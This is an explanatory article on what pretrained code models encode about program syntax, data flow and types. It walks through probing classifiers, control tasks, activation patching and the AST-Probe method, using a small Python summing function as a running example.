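# What pretrained code models know about program syntax and semantics, and whether it explains their robustness

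## What structure does a program have, and what is a pretrained code model?

A pretrained code model is a neural network that has learned to predict source code by training on a very large collection of it, mostly from public GitHub repositories. Developers then either train it further for a particular job or prompt it directly. *A Survey of Neural Code Intelligence* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists several core jobs, including finishing a half-written line, finding and repairing bugs, translating between programming languages, and clone detection (deciding whether two pieces of code are near-copies or do the same work).

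The network receives a program as a string of text, but a program follows stricter rules than most text. A compiler or interpreter parses it by fixed rules so that it can run, and the names of local variables don't affect the result. Researchers have asked how much of this formal structure the networks learn in training. Some examine the network's internal state, mostly with probes, which are small classifiers that try to predict a property of the program from that state. Others rewrite a program without changing what it does and check whether the network's answer changes. One would expect a network that encodes the structure well to give the same answer after such a rewrite. It is hard to establish whether this is true, partly because "structure" can mean several different things.

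### Four structures in a five-line function

This Python function adds up a list of integers:

```python
def sum_list(values):          # line 1
    total = 0                  # line 2
    for v in values:           # line 3
        total = total + v      # line 4
    return total               # line 5
```

Its syntax tree (AST, for abstract syntax tree) shows how the tokens group into expressions, statements and functions. A parser builds the tree without running anything:

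```
function sum_list
├─ parameter: values
├─ assignment
│  ├─ target: total
│  └─ value: 0
├─ for loop
│  ├─ loop variable: v
│  ├─ runs over: values
│  └─ body
│     └─ assignment
│        ├─ target: total
│        └─ value: addition
│           ├─ total
│           └─ v
└─ return
   └─ total
```

The tree places the addition inside an assignment inside a loop. It has no edge between the `total` on line 5 and the `total` on line 2, which are just two leaves with the same label.

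Data flow fills that gap. It links each use of a variable to the places where the program set its value:

| Use of a variable | Where its value may come from |
|---|---|
| `values`, line 3 | the parameter on line 1 |
| `v`, line 4 | the loop variable on line 3 |
| `total`, right-hand side of line 4 | line 2 on the first pass, line 4 on later passes |
| `total`, line 5 | line 4, or line 2 if the list is empty |

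That makes six links. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *GraphCodeBERT*, use a slightly richer graph. They also draw an edge from every variable on the right of an assignment to the variable on its left, so on line 4 both `total` and `v` feed the new `total`. They argue that this graph matters because programmers name things badly. In `v = max_value - min_value`, the name `v` is uninformative, but the edges from `max_value` and `min_value` help a reader work out what it means.

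Control flow is the set of orders in which the statements can run. Here line 2 leads to line 3. Line 3 leads to line 4 while elements remain and to line 5 once the list runs out, and line 4 always leads back to line 3.

A variable's type is the kind of value it holds. `values` is a list of integers, and `v` and `total` are integers, though the program doesn't declare these types. In C++, Java or Go, the compiler fixes every variable's type before the program runs, but a reader of Python has to infer types from evidence such as the `0` on line 2.

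### Two edits that leave the behaviour alone

A behaviour-preserving edit changes the program text and leaves what the program does unchanged. (Many papers call it a semantics-preserving transformation.) One such edit renames the accumulator, the variable that collects the sum, and here the new name is a misleading one:

```python
def sum_list(values):
    largest = 0
    for v in values:
        largest = largest + v
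    return largest
```

Another replaces the `for` loop with a `while` loop and a counter:

```python
def sum_list(values):
    total = 0
    i = 0
    while i < len(values):
        v = values[i]
        total = total + v
        i = i + 1
    return total
```

Both edits preserve the function's behavior only under certain conditions. The rename has to change all four occurrences and must not use a name that is already taken, so changing `total` to `v` would break the function. In one of its experiments, *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) guards against such mistakes by checking that the renamed program still parses and compiles and that it matches the original in everything except the names. The `while` version returns the same sum for any list, but unlike the original, it fails on a Python generator, which has no length. Calling a program's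 behavior "unchanged" therefore always means that it is unchanged for some agreed set of inputs.

| | `total` becomes `largest` | `for` becomes `while` |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax tree | same shape, new label on four leaves | different loop node, a new condition, three new assignments |
| Data flow | same links | links of `total` survive; new links for `i`, and `v` now depends on `i` too |
| Control flow | same | still one loop, with one more statement before it and two more inside |
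| Types | same | same for the old variables, plus a new integer `i` |

The rename is the cleaner test because it leaves all four structures intact. If a model's answer changes after the rename, the answer must have depended partly on the name. A changed answer after the loop edit is more ambiguous, because that edit changes the tree and enlarges parts of the other structures.

### From tokens to hidden states

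Most code models receive tokens, which are short pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary, and none of these structures. *Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023), for example, uses byte-pair encoding, which builds the vocabulary by repeatedly merging character sequences that often appear next to each other. A common name usually becomes one token and a rare name several, so even a rename that doesn't change what the program does can change the length of the input.

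The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state. GraphCodeBERT (Guo et al., 2020) has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 93 layers and hidden states of 7,168 numbers, according to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026).

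Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, and Guo and colleagues write one head as

$$\text{head} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ (queries, keys and values) are three linear projections of the hidden states, and $d_k$ is the length of a query or key vector. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score for that pair. The softmax turns a token's scores into weights that sum to one, and the head's output for that token is the weighted average of the values. For the `total` on line 5, for example, a head could put most of its weight on the `total` on line 4. The mask $M$ is 0 where one token may attend to another and minus infinity where it may not, which forces the weight to zero.

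The rest of the layer, in GraphCodeBERT, is

$$G^{n} = \text{LN}(\text{MultiAttn}(H^{n-1}) + H^{n-1}), \qquad H^{n} = \text{LN}(\text{FFN}(G^{n}) + G^{n})$$

where $H^{n}$ holds the hidden states after layer $n$, MultiAttn combines the heads, FFN is a small network that works on each token separately, and LN rescales the numbers. Because of the plus signs, a layer adds to the vector it received and does not replace it. The running sum at a token position is the residual stream, and it is why something an early layer computed can still be available to a late one.

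This description fits almost every model that researchers have probed, but not every current model. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that 69 of Kimi K3's 93 layers use linear attention, which carries a fixed-size state along the text, so only the other 24 keep a full index of the context. Kimi K3's layers also use a separate attention score to read the residual streams of earlier layers. Methods that assume the residual stream is one plain running sum would need some adapting.

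### Encoders, encoder-decoders and decoders

An encoder produces one vector per token, and each token can draw on every other token to its left and right. CodeBERT is the standard example. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBERT*, trained this 125-million-parameter network on six programming languages, using 2.1 million functions with documentation and 6.4 million without. One training objective was masked language modelling, in which the model predicted a hidden 15% of the tokens from the rest. The other was replaced token detection, in which simple generator models filled hidden positions with plausible alternatives and CodeBERT labelled every token as original or replaced.

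Neither objective is defined in terms of syntax or data flow. If the hidden token is the second `total` on line 4, knowing the data flow would help the model predict it, but so would copying a name that appears three more times in the same function, and the training signal is the same either way.

Guo and colleagues tried to get the model to use program structure. They started from CodeBERT's parameters, parsed each function, extracted its data-flow graph, and appended the variable occurrences (eight in `sum_list`) to the input as extra nodes. The mask $M$ allowed a node to attend to another node only along a data-flow edge. They kept masked language modelling and added two objectives. For edge prediction, they picked 20% of the nodes, hid their data-flow edges, and had the model predict which pairs were connected. For node alignment, they hid the links between nodes and code tokens and had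 the model predict which token each variable came from.

Data flow brought a modest gain. On code search, where the model ranks functions against an English query, GraphCodeBERT scored 0.713 in mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by the position of the right answer). Without data flow it scored 0.693, the same as CodeBERT. Guo and colleagues also tested a function that computes both the sum and the mean of an array and returns the sum. When they changed one letter so that it returned the mean, the version without data flow still gave 0.86 probability to the description "Return sum value of an array". The full model gave it 0.46, just under the 0.5 threshold. This edit is the reverse of the two above, since it changes the behaviour but barely changes the text. It is a single example with a thin margin, but it shows what the extra objectives were for. GraphCodeBERT also takes the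 graph as input when in use, so finding data flow in its hidden states under those conditions would be much less surprising than finding it in CodeBERT's.

An encoder-decoder has an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that writes the output one token at a time. *CodeT5* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) builds one around identifiers, the names that programmers give to variables and functions. *A Syntax-Guided Multi-Task Learning Approach for Turducken-Style Code Generation* (2023) describes its four training tasks: restoring hidden spans of text, tagging which tokens are identifiers, restoring identifiers after hiding all of them, and generating code from comments and comments from code. Hiding every identifier prevents the model from copying a name from elsewhere in the code. In `sum_list` it would remove `sum_list`, `values`, `total` and `v` together, and the model would have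 to recover `total` from a zero, a loop, an addition and a return. This makes structure useful, but it teaches the model which names usually go with which structure, which could help or hurt it on `largest`.

A decoder drops the separate encoder and predicts each token from the tokens before it. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

so the loss is small when the model gives high probability to the token that actually comes next. The mask blocks everything to the right. One consequence for anyone looking inside is that a decoder's hidden state at the `total` on line 2 cannot contain the fact that a loop will update it, because the loop has not appeared yet. An encoder's hidden state at the same token can.

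Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023) trained *StarCoder*, a 15.5-billion-parameter decoder with 40 layers, on one trillion tokens from more than 80 programming languages, then on 35 billion tokens of Python. Rozière and colleagues started from Llama 2, a general language model, and trained most sizes of Code Llama on another 500 billion tokens, 85% of them code. Both groups also wanted a model that could fill a gap in the middle of a file. Rozière and colleagues cut a document at two random points and rearranged the pieces, using special markers, so that the middle came last. The model still predicts from left to right, but it has processed the code on both sides by the time it reaches the middle.

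Nearly all current models are decoders, and next-token prediction is only their first stage of training. According to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), this is usually followed by supervised fine-tuning on worked examples, then reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. For code, the reward can depend on whether the program passes its tests, whereas the objectives above score guesses about a program's text or graph without running it.

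Reading hidden states requires access to a model's weights, which the companies behind many of the strongest models do not publish. This is less of an obstacle than it was, because some open-weight models now score about as well as closed ones. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists 90.6% for the open-weight DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, and 89.1% for Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5, though the test set-ups differed. Most published probing work still concerns much smaller and older models.

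### Good scores, apparent structure, and a misleading name

Models can clearly code. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) tracks scores from independent test set-ups. In October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49%, and by July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 97%.

Code models also appear to represent program structure internally. Yin, Gu and Shen (2026), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, studied two decoders, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and found that the lower layers mostly encode the syntax of the particular programming language, while the middle layers encode more abstract information that carries over between languages. Earlier work supports this, at least for syntax. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) summarises a 2022 study by Troshin and Chirkova as showing that probes can recover syntax and properties of names, but are less successful at detecting whether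 two programs mean the same thing.

Yet names can mislead these models. The same summary includes work from 2022 in which plausible renaming alone caused failures. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tested misleading names like `largest` and found that models made more high-confidence errors. It attributes these errors to the renamed identifiers rather than to difficulty with the program's structure, which the renaming did not change.

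It is reasonable for a model to rely somewhat on names, because programmers usually call a variable `total` when it holds a sum, and a model that ignored names would lose useful evidence. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* describes a tension between using informative names and remaining robust when they change, and notes that its behavioural results do not identify a mechanism inside the model. There are at least two possible explanations for a model's errors on the `largest` example. The probes may have found less structure than they seemed to, perhaps because they relied partly on the names. Or the hidden states may encode the structure, but the computation that produces the answer uses the name anyway.

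## What does a probe measure, and what can its score show?

To probe a code model for variables' types, a researcher freezes the model's weights and runs it over thousands of programs whose types a compiler or type checker has determined. For each program, the researcher saves one layer's hidden state at a chosen token and pairs it with the correct type. The researcher trains a small classifier, the probe, on most of these pairs and measures its accuracy on programs left out of training. Repeating this for every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth.

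The usual classifier is linear. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write it in essentially this form:

$$p(y \mid h) = \text{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $A$ is a matrix with one row per possible label, and $b$ is a vector of offsets. Each label's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$ plus an offset, and training changes only $A$ and $b$. Such a simple classifier can't compute much, so if it succeeds, the code model has presumably already computed most of what the prediction requires.

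*TypeProbe* (Gorgone and Carcassi, 2026) ran this kind of experiment on two decoders, SantaCoder and the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama. Each program defines two functions that accept different types, then calls one of them with part of the function's name blanked out. The probe reads the hidden state at the point where the model is about to fill in the blank, and predicts which of eight types the argument has: string, boolean, integer, float, or a list of any one of these. On Python without type annotations, the Code Llama probe did best at layer 16 of 32, where its accuracy was about 96.5%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

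### Subtracting what the probe could have memorised

A score above random guessing isn't enough to show that the model encodes a property, because the probe may have learned the task by itself. A hidden state usually makes it easy to identify the word it came from, so a probe could learn that `count` tends to be an integer and `name` a string, even if the model encodes nothing about types.

Hewitt and Liang measure this with a control task. They give every distinct word one random label and keep that label wherever the word appears. In the type example, `total` might become "list of strings" and `v` "boolean" in every program. These labels have nothing to do with types, so the probe can only do well by recognising each word and recalling its label. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

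$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

They tried this on English part-of-speech tagging with hidden states from ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Hidden states from | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
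| Linear | ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | an untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The larger probe gains 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the control, so we can learn little about ELMo from its high accuracy. Layer 1 has the higher accuracy but layer 2 has the higher selectivity, so the choice of layer also depends on the measure. The strongest reason for caution is in the last row, where a network that had learned nothing from context came within a point of ELMo.

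In the type experiment, the control score was about 12.5%, so selectivity was 96.5 − 12.5 = 84, out of a possible 87.5. However, Gorgone and Carcassi's control drew a fresh random label for every token instead of assigning one label to each word. Memorising these labels can't help a probe on new programs, so even a huge probe would score about 12.5% on the control. Their selectivity is therefore accuracy minus a constant, and it doesn't measure memorisation.

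They consider this a reasonable approximation because they had also randomised the names and literal values in every program, which left the probe no informative names to memorise. That seems right, but it means the random names are what prevent memorisation, and the control adds very little. When they named variables after the wrong type, selectivity fell from 84 to 61. The probe had never trained on names that hint at types, so the association between names and types probably came from the model itself.

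*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that accuracy on a control task comes only from the probe. A random label depends only on the word, so hidden states that clearly preserve the word make the control task easier for any probe. The paper's prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

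Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit all the labels to a receiver who already has the hidden states. The message is short when the property is easy to extract and long when the probe has to memorise a lot. The score therefore includes the effort needed to extract the property, and they report that it needs less tuning than selectivity does.

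### Tree distances and clusters

Eight labels are enough for types, but a syntax tree relates every token to every other. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, turned the tree into a set of distances. Let $d(i,j)$ be the number of edges on the path between words $i$ and $j$ in the tree. Their probe learns a matrix $B$ for which

$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2 \approx d(i,j)$$

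It finds $B$ by minimising the average gap between the two sides over all pairs of words:

$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \Big|\, d(i,j) - \lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2 \,\Big|$$

where $s$ runs over sentences and $|s|$ is a sentence's length. Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* uses the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food". The word "store" comes right before "was" but is four edges away from it in the tree, whereas "chef" is only one edge away. A good $B$ has to put "chef" close to "was" and "store" far from it, against the word order. The researcher then links all the words by the cheapest set of connections (a minimum spanning tree) to get the predicted tree. These links have no direction, so a separate matrix predicts each word's depth from the squared length of $Bh_i$. Hewitt and Manning found suitable matrices for ELMo and for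 BERT, the English encoder whose design CodeBERT follows, but not for their baselines.

The method doesn't carry over directly to code. Every word is a node in the English trees, but in a program's syntax tree the tokens are leaves, and nodes such as "assignment" have no token of their own. In `sum_list`, the `total` and `v` inside the addition are two edges apart, while that `v` is seven edges from the `total` in the return statement. No two leaves are one edge apart, so a spanning tree over tokens can't be the syntax tree. AST-Probe, a later method designed for code, encodes the tree differently.

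Another approach avoids training a classifier altogether. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DirectProbe*, point out that the choice of classifier affects the result, and that even the same classifier can vary by about 8% between training runs on one of their tasks. Their method looks for clusters in the hidden states:

1. Treat each labelled example as its own cluster.
2. Take the two closest clusters with the same label and merge them, unless the region spanned by the merged cluster would overlap a cluster with a different label.
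3. Repeat until no more merges are possible.

If each label has exactly one cluster, a linear classifier can separate the training examples perfectly. On a task with 17 parts of speech, BERT produced 17 clusters. The larger RoBERTa model produced 1,487, yet a linear classifier could fit 99.97% of its training examples. The cluster count shows whether perfect separation is possible, but it is a poor guide to how close a model comes to it. The distances between clusters are more informative. In a task about the roles of prepositions, the closest of three distance bands held 54% of the label pairs but accounted for about 97% of a classifier's mistakes.

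The test also needs plenty of data. CodeBERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, and in a space of that size a flat boundary can separate up to 769 points in general position under any labeling. With only a few hundred examples, even random labels would look perfectly encoded.

DirectProbe still depends on labelled examples and on the researcher's choice of property. The same is true of studies that skip the classifier by treating strong attention weights as edges in a tree.

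### What can inflate a score or hide a result

Shrinking a probe limits memorisation but can make the probe too weak. When Hewitt and Liang trained probes to find each word's parent in an English syntax tree, probes with hidden layers were the most accurate, even after tuning for selectivity. Some of the tree information seems to be in a form that simpler probes can't extract. A linear probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a property.

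Selectivity also does not account for cues beyond the identity of single words. A probe can rely on something that merely tends to occur with the property being probed. In English, for example, it can guess that "chef" is the subject of "cooked" from the meanings of the words alone. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity to mean that the hidden states genuinely encode the property.

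Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) tested for this in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* They trained syntax probes on ordinary English sentences, then tested them on sentences in which invented words replaced many of the real ones. They called these Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's poem. The invented words had the right endings and parts of speech, so each sentence kept its syntax tree but lost much of its meaning. A probe that relied only on syntax should have scored the same on both kinds of sentence.

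All the probes got worse. The one that predicts the tree's edges lost an average of 15.4 percentage points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. The structural probe was scored on how well its predicted distances matched the true ones, and compared with a baseline that ignores the words and returns the most common tree for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037. GPT-2 fell slightly below an even cruder baseline that links each word to its neighbour.

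So the probes had relied on word meaning, but this doesn't show that the models lack syntax. BERT still beat the best baseline by 20.4 points on the edge-predicting probe. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell also say that the drop may reflect a weakness of the probes, which were trained only on normal sentences. Invented words are unusual input for the models too, so part of the drop could come from worse hidden states. Code is better suited to this test, because replacing every local name with a meaningless one can leave a valid program with the same tree.

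The choice of token also matters, because in a decoder, a probe placed on too early a token will miss structure that the model picks up later. Small mistakes can also hide a result. Gorgone and Carcassi found that their software had split the blank marker into four tokens when it prepared Code Llama's input, and accuracy rose once they fixed this.

Position can also inflate a score. If function parameters in a dataset are mostly strings and later variables are mostly integers, a probe can predict types well from how far into the program a variable appears. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in written chains of reasoning. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state into another run of the model will succeed, and copying succeeds more often with states from earlier positions. One control gives all the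 states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so that only position can help predict the label. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled version, so their scores reflect more than position.

Near-duplicates are a particular problem in code datasets because programmers often copy functions. If `sum_list` is in the training set and a copy with one changed name is in the test set, the probe can score well by matching the two. To prevent this, researchers have to remove close copies before splitting the data, and ideally keep all of a repository's code in the same set. Splitting by individual function is not enough. In work on English, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) took a similar precaution in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, ensuring that no word associated with the probed property appeared in both the training and test data.

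### Decodable, used, and used reliably

Even a probe with every control in place only shows that information is available in the hidden states. Claims about what the model does with that information need other evidence:

| Claim | What it means for the type of `total` | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A probe can predict "integer" from the hidden state | Accuracy on unseen programs, with controls |
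| Used | Changing this information changes the model's answer | A direct change to the hidden state |
| Used reliably | The model still relies on it after someone renames `total` or rewrites the loop | The same test across many programs and edits |

A model can encode information it doesn't need for its task. Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the task, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help. They then probed the networks for tense on ordinary sentences. The probe scored 82.8% on one network trained only on the past tense and 82.9% on a network of the same design trained on an equal amount of mixed-tense data, where chance was 50%. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, scores fell to between about 61%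 and 64%, but whether tense was useful for the task still made little difference.

They also built an artificial version in which two strings match if they begin with the same letter, and inserted the letter "c" at random into half the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, even though it had no bearing on the answer. Their networks were small and older than today's designs, but the same logic applies to other architectures. It is probably even more relevant to large code models, because pretraining rewards them for tracking many things that a particular task, such as clone detection, may not need.

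*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews experiments that change a model's hidden states to test whether the model uses the information a probe finds, and their results conflict. In 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a language model's hidden states, and the model got better at matching verbs to their subjects. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues found that removing properties that probes could read easily didn't always reduce the model's performance much.

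Removal is harder than it looks. The simplest method deletes the direction that the probe found:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length one. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, did this and then trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe was as accurate as the old one in every case tested, including one where both scored 100%. Jiang explains this with a hidden state that stores the same value twice, $h = (y, y)$. If the probe reads the first copy, deleting its direction leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read the second. If the model also reads the second copy, its output won't change, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that it never needed $y$.

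Jiang then kept deleting directions until no linear probe could beat chance. This lowered the relative accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89%, while deleting the same number of random directions lowered it by under 3%. The probe did best several layers after the layer where deletion did the most damage. A probe's peak at layer 16 of Code Llama therefore doesn't show that the model uses types there.

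### Activation patching and steering

Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a procedure that would go like this for types:

1. Run the model on a program with `x = 0` and save its hidden states.
2. Run it on the same program with `x = ""`, but overwrite the hidden state at one token and layer with the saved one.
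3. Ask for the type of `x` in both versions, and check whether the patch moves the answer from `str` towards `int`.
4. Repeat for other tokens and layers.

They prefer to measure the gap between the model's raw scores for `int` and `str`, because this picks up partial effects that don't change the final answer.

If the answer changes, the copied state contains something that the model uses on this pair of programs. Copying from a run with the right answer into one with the wrong answer tests whether a state is enough to restore the right answer, while copying the other way tests whether the model needs that state to keep it. These tests can disagree. If two attention heads each carry the type, breaking either one alone leaves the answer intact, so both look unnecessary. If the answer requires both heads, restoring only one does not restore it. Models can also have backup heads that take over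 when another head fails, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which they made up about 70% of the lost effect.

A patch also transfers everything that differs between the two runs. Suppose a model describes `sum_list` correctly when the accumulator is named `total` and incorrectly when it is named `largest`. Copying a hidden state from the correct run into the other might restore the right description, but that state may contain the helpful name as well as any data-flow information the model has computed, so we can't tell from the patch alone which of them restored the description.

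In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found that changing the metric or the way of corrupting the input could also lead to different interpretations. They suspect that some corruptions push a model into abnormal states.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, point out another problem with patching one place at a time. If patching an attention head shifts a score by 0.5, the experiment generally can't show whether the shift would still be 0.5 if an earlier head changed. In 171 of 185 runs on three language models, the kind of interaction they looked for showed up more than ten times as strongly, in mean square, when they patched two places together. The interaction may still be small in practice. In a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, changing the earlier head altered the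 later head's effect by a median of only 2.62%.

Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the hidden state:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The vector $v$ might be the probe's weights for "integer", or the average hidden state for integers minus the average for strings, and $\alpha$ sets how much of it is added. If adding it makes the model write `int` more often, later layers respond to that direction. Gorgone and Carcassi cite steering work on code models that suggests these models have a controllable mechanism for predicting types. But steering shows only that a direction *can* drive the output, not that it normally does. The evidence is weaker still if $\alpha$ is so large that the model would never produce such a state by itself.

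A failed attempt is also ambiguous. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) interprets high probe accuracy with little effect on behaviour as a sign that the probe has found a quirk of the dataset. The information could also be real, with the model reading it from a different direction, as in Jiang's example of the value stored twice.

Such mismatches are common. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether four models encode which broader category a concept belongs to. Probes on Qwen3 14B were often reasonably accurate, but the directions they found had little effect on the model's word predictions. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) studied a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using a sparse autoencoder to split the hidden state into separate features. The features most aligned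 with the probe overlapped by only about 12% with those most important to the model's output. Removing features important to both the probe and the output flipped up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for features important only to the probe and 1% for random features.

These interventions show that a model reliably uses a property only if researchers repeat them across many programs and edits, because a patching result covers only the kinds of input tested. A code model might follow data flow when a variable is called `x` but rely on the name when it is called `largest`. Patching on the `x` programs would show that the model uses data flow, yet the model would still fail after the variable was renamed `largest`.

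## Can the syntax tree be recovered from hidden states?

The structural probe cannot recover tree nodes that have no token of their own. *AST-Probe* (Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado, 2022) avoids this problem by rewriting the tree as three lists. Each entry belongs to a token or to the gap between two neighbouring tokens. A probe predicts the entries from hidden states, and a simple procedure turns them back into a labelled tree.

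This method recovered most of the syntax tree, though far from all of it, from the hidden states of small code models. A model trained on English came surprisingly close to matching them, which makes the result harder to interpret.

### Turning a tree into lists

They parse each program with tree-sitter, an open-source parser that makes every token a leaf, including `=` and `:`. They then reshape the tree so that every internal node has exactly two children:

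- If a node has three or more children, the first stays in place and the rest go under an extra node labelled ∅.
- If a node has only one child, the two merge and the new node carries both labels.
- If a chain of such nodes ends in a single token, as with the one-word statement `break`, the chain disappears and the token carries its label.

Line 4 of `sum_list`, `total = total + v`, becomes:

```
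block + expression statement + assignment    height 4
├─ total
└─ ∅                                         height 3
   ├─ =
   └─ addition                               height 2
      ├─ total
      └─ ∅                                   height 1
         ├─ +
         └─ v
```

A node's height is the number of steps down to its farthest token. For each pair of neighbouring tokens, the list $d$ gives the height of the lowest node that contains both, so here $d = (4, 3, 2, 1)$, and the list $c$ gives that node's label. The list $u$ gives any label that a token took over from a deleted chain. No token in `sum_list` has such a label, but a `break` would.

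For the whole body of the function, the values of $d$ are the numbers in square brackets:

```
line 2:  total [2] = [1] 0                      [11]
line 3:  for [9] v [8] in [7] values [6] :      [5]
line 4:  total [4] = [3] total [2] + [1] v      [10]
line 5:  return [1] total
```

The tree is rebuilt by cutting the code at the largest number, then cutting each piece the same way until only single tokens are left. The 11 separates `total = 0` from everything after it, and in the remainder, the 10 separates the loop from `return total`. Each cut takes its label from $c$, and the final step is to remove the ∅ nodes and unfold the merged labels. Only the ranking of the numbers matters, so $(40, 7, 3, 1)$ would give the same tree for line 4.

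### Predicting the lists and scoring the tree

The probe predicts each entry of $d$ from the hidden states of the two tokens on either side of the gap:

$$\hat d_i = \lVert B h_{i-1} - B h_i \rVert^2$$

Each hidden state has 768 numbers, and the matrix $B$ reduces it to 128. Training keeps the rows of $B$ close to length one and perpendicular to each other, so $B$ can select part of the hidden state but cannot stretch it. Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado call the selected part the syntactic subspace. Since only the order of the distances matters, they train $B$ with a ranking loss:

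$$\mathcal{L}_d = \sum_{i<j} \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - \text{sign}(d_i - d_j)(\hat d_i - \hat d_j)\bigr)$$

Two gaps with different heights add nothing to the loss once their predicted distances are in the right order and at least 1 apart. To predict $c$, the probe learns one vector per label and picks the label whose vector has the largest dot product with $Bh_{i-1} - Bh_i$. It predicts $u$ in the same way from $Bh_i$ alone.

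The score compares the nodes of the rebuilt tree with those of the real one. A predicted node is correct if it has the same label and covers the same tokens as a real node. Precision is the share of predicted nodes that are correct, recall is the share of real nodes that the probe found, and F1 is their harmonic mean.

This score can be high even when the predicted tree changes what the program does. Suppose the probe puts `return total` inside the loop, which would make the function return after the first element. The body of `sum_list` has nine labelled nodes, and the mistake changes the extent of only two, the loop and its block. Precision and recall are both 7/9, so F1 is 0.78, which is higher than any model in the study scored on Python.

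### How much of the tree comes back

Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado trained the probe on 20,000 functions per language and tested it on 4,000. For each model, the table gives the best layer's F1, with the layer in brackets:

| Model | Python | JavaScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.75 (4) | 0.72 (4) | 0.82 (5) |
| CodeBERT | 0.75 (5) | 0.72 (5) | 0.81 (5) |
| CodeT5, encoder only | 0.70 (7) | 0.67 (6) | 0.78 (8) |
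| CodeBERTa, a 6-layer code model | 0.67 (4) | 0.65 (5) | 0.78 (4) |
| RoBERTa, trained on English | 0.68 (5) | 0.66 (8) | 0.77 (5) |
| CodeBERT's token vectors with untrained layers | 0.37 (10) | 0.36 (11) | 0.47 (11) |
| CodeBERT's token vectors alone | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.46 |

Unlike in Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech test, the untrained network falls far behind, scoring about half as much as the best model on Python. The two baselines at the bottom show that the probe can't build good trees from token identity or from a random mixture of the surrounding tokens, so training must have added useful information to the hidden states.

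RoBERTa, which was pretrained on English prose, achieves more than four-fifths of the best code model's improvement over the baselines in all three languages. Most of what the probe uses is therefore available without pretraining on code, perhaps because a model trained on English already tracks brackets, punctuation and which neighbouring words belong together. Pretraining on code adds at most 0.07, and GraphCodeBERT's extra training on data flow adds less than 0.01 over CodeBERT.

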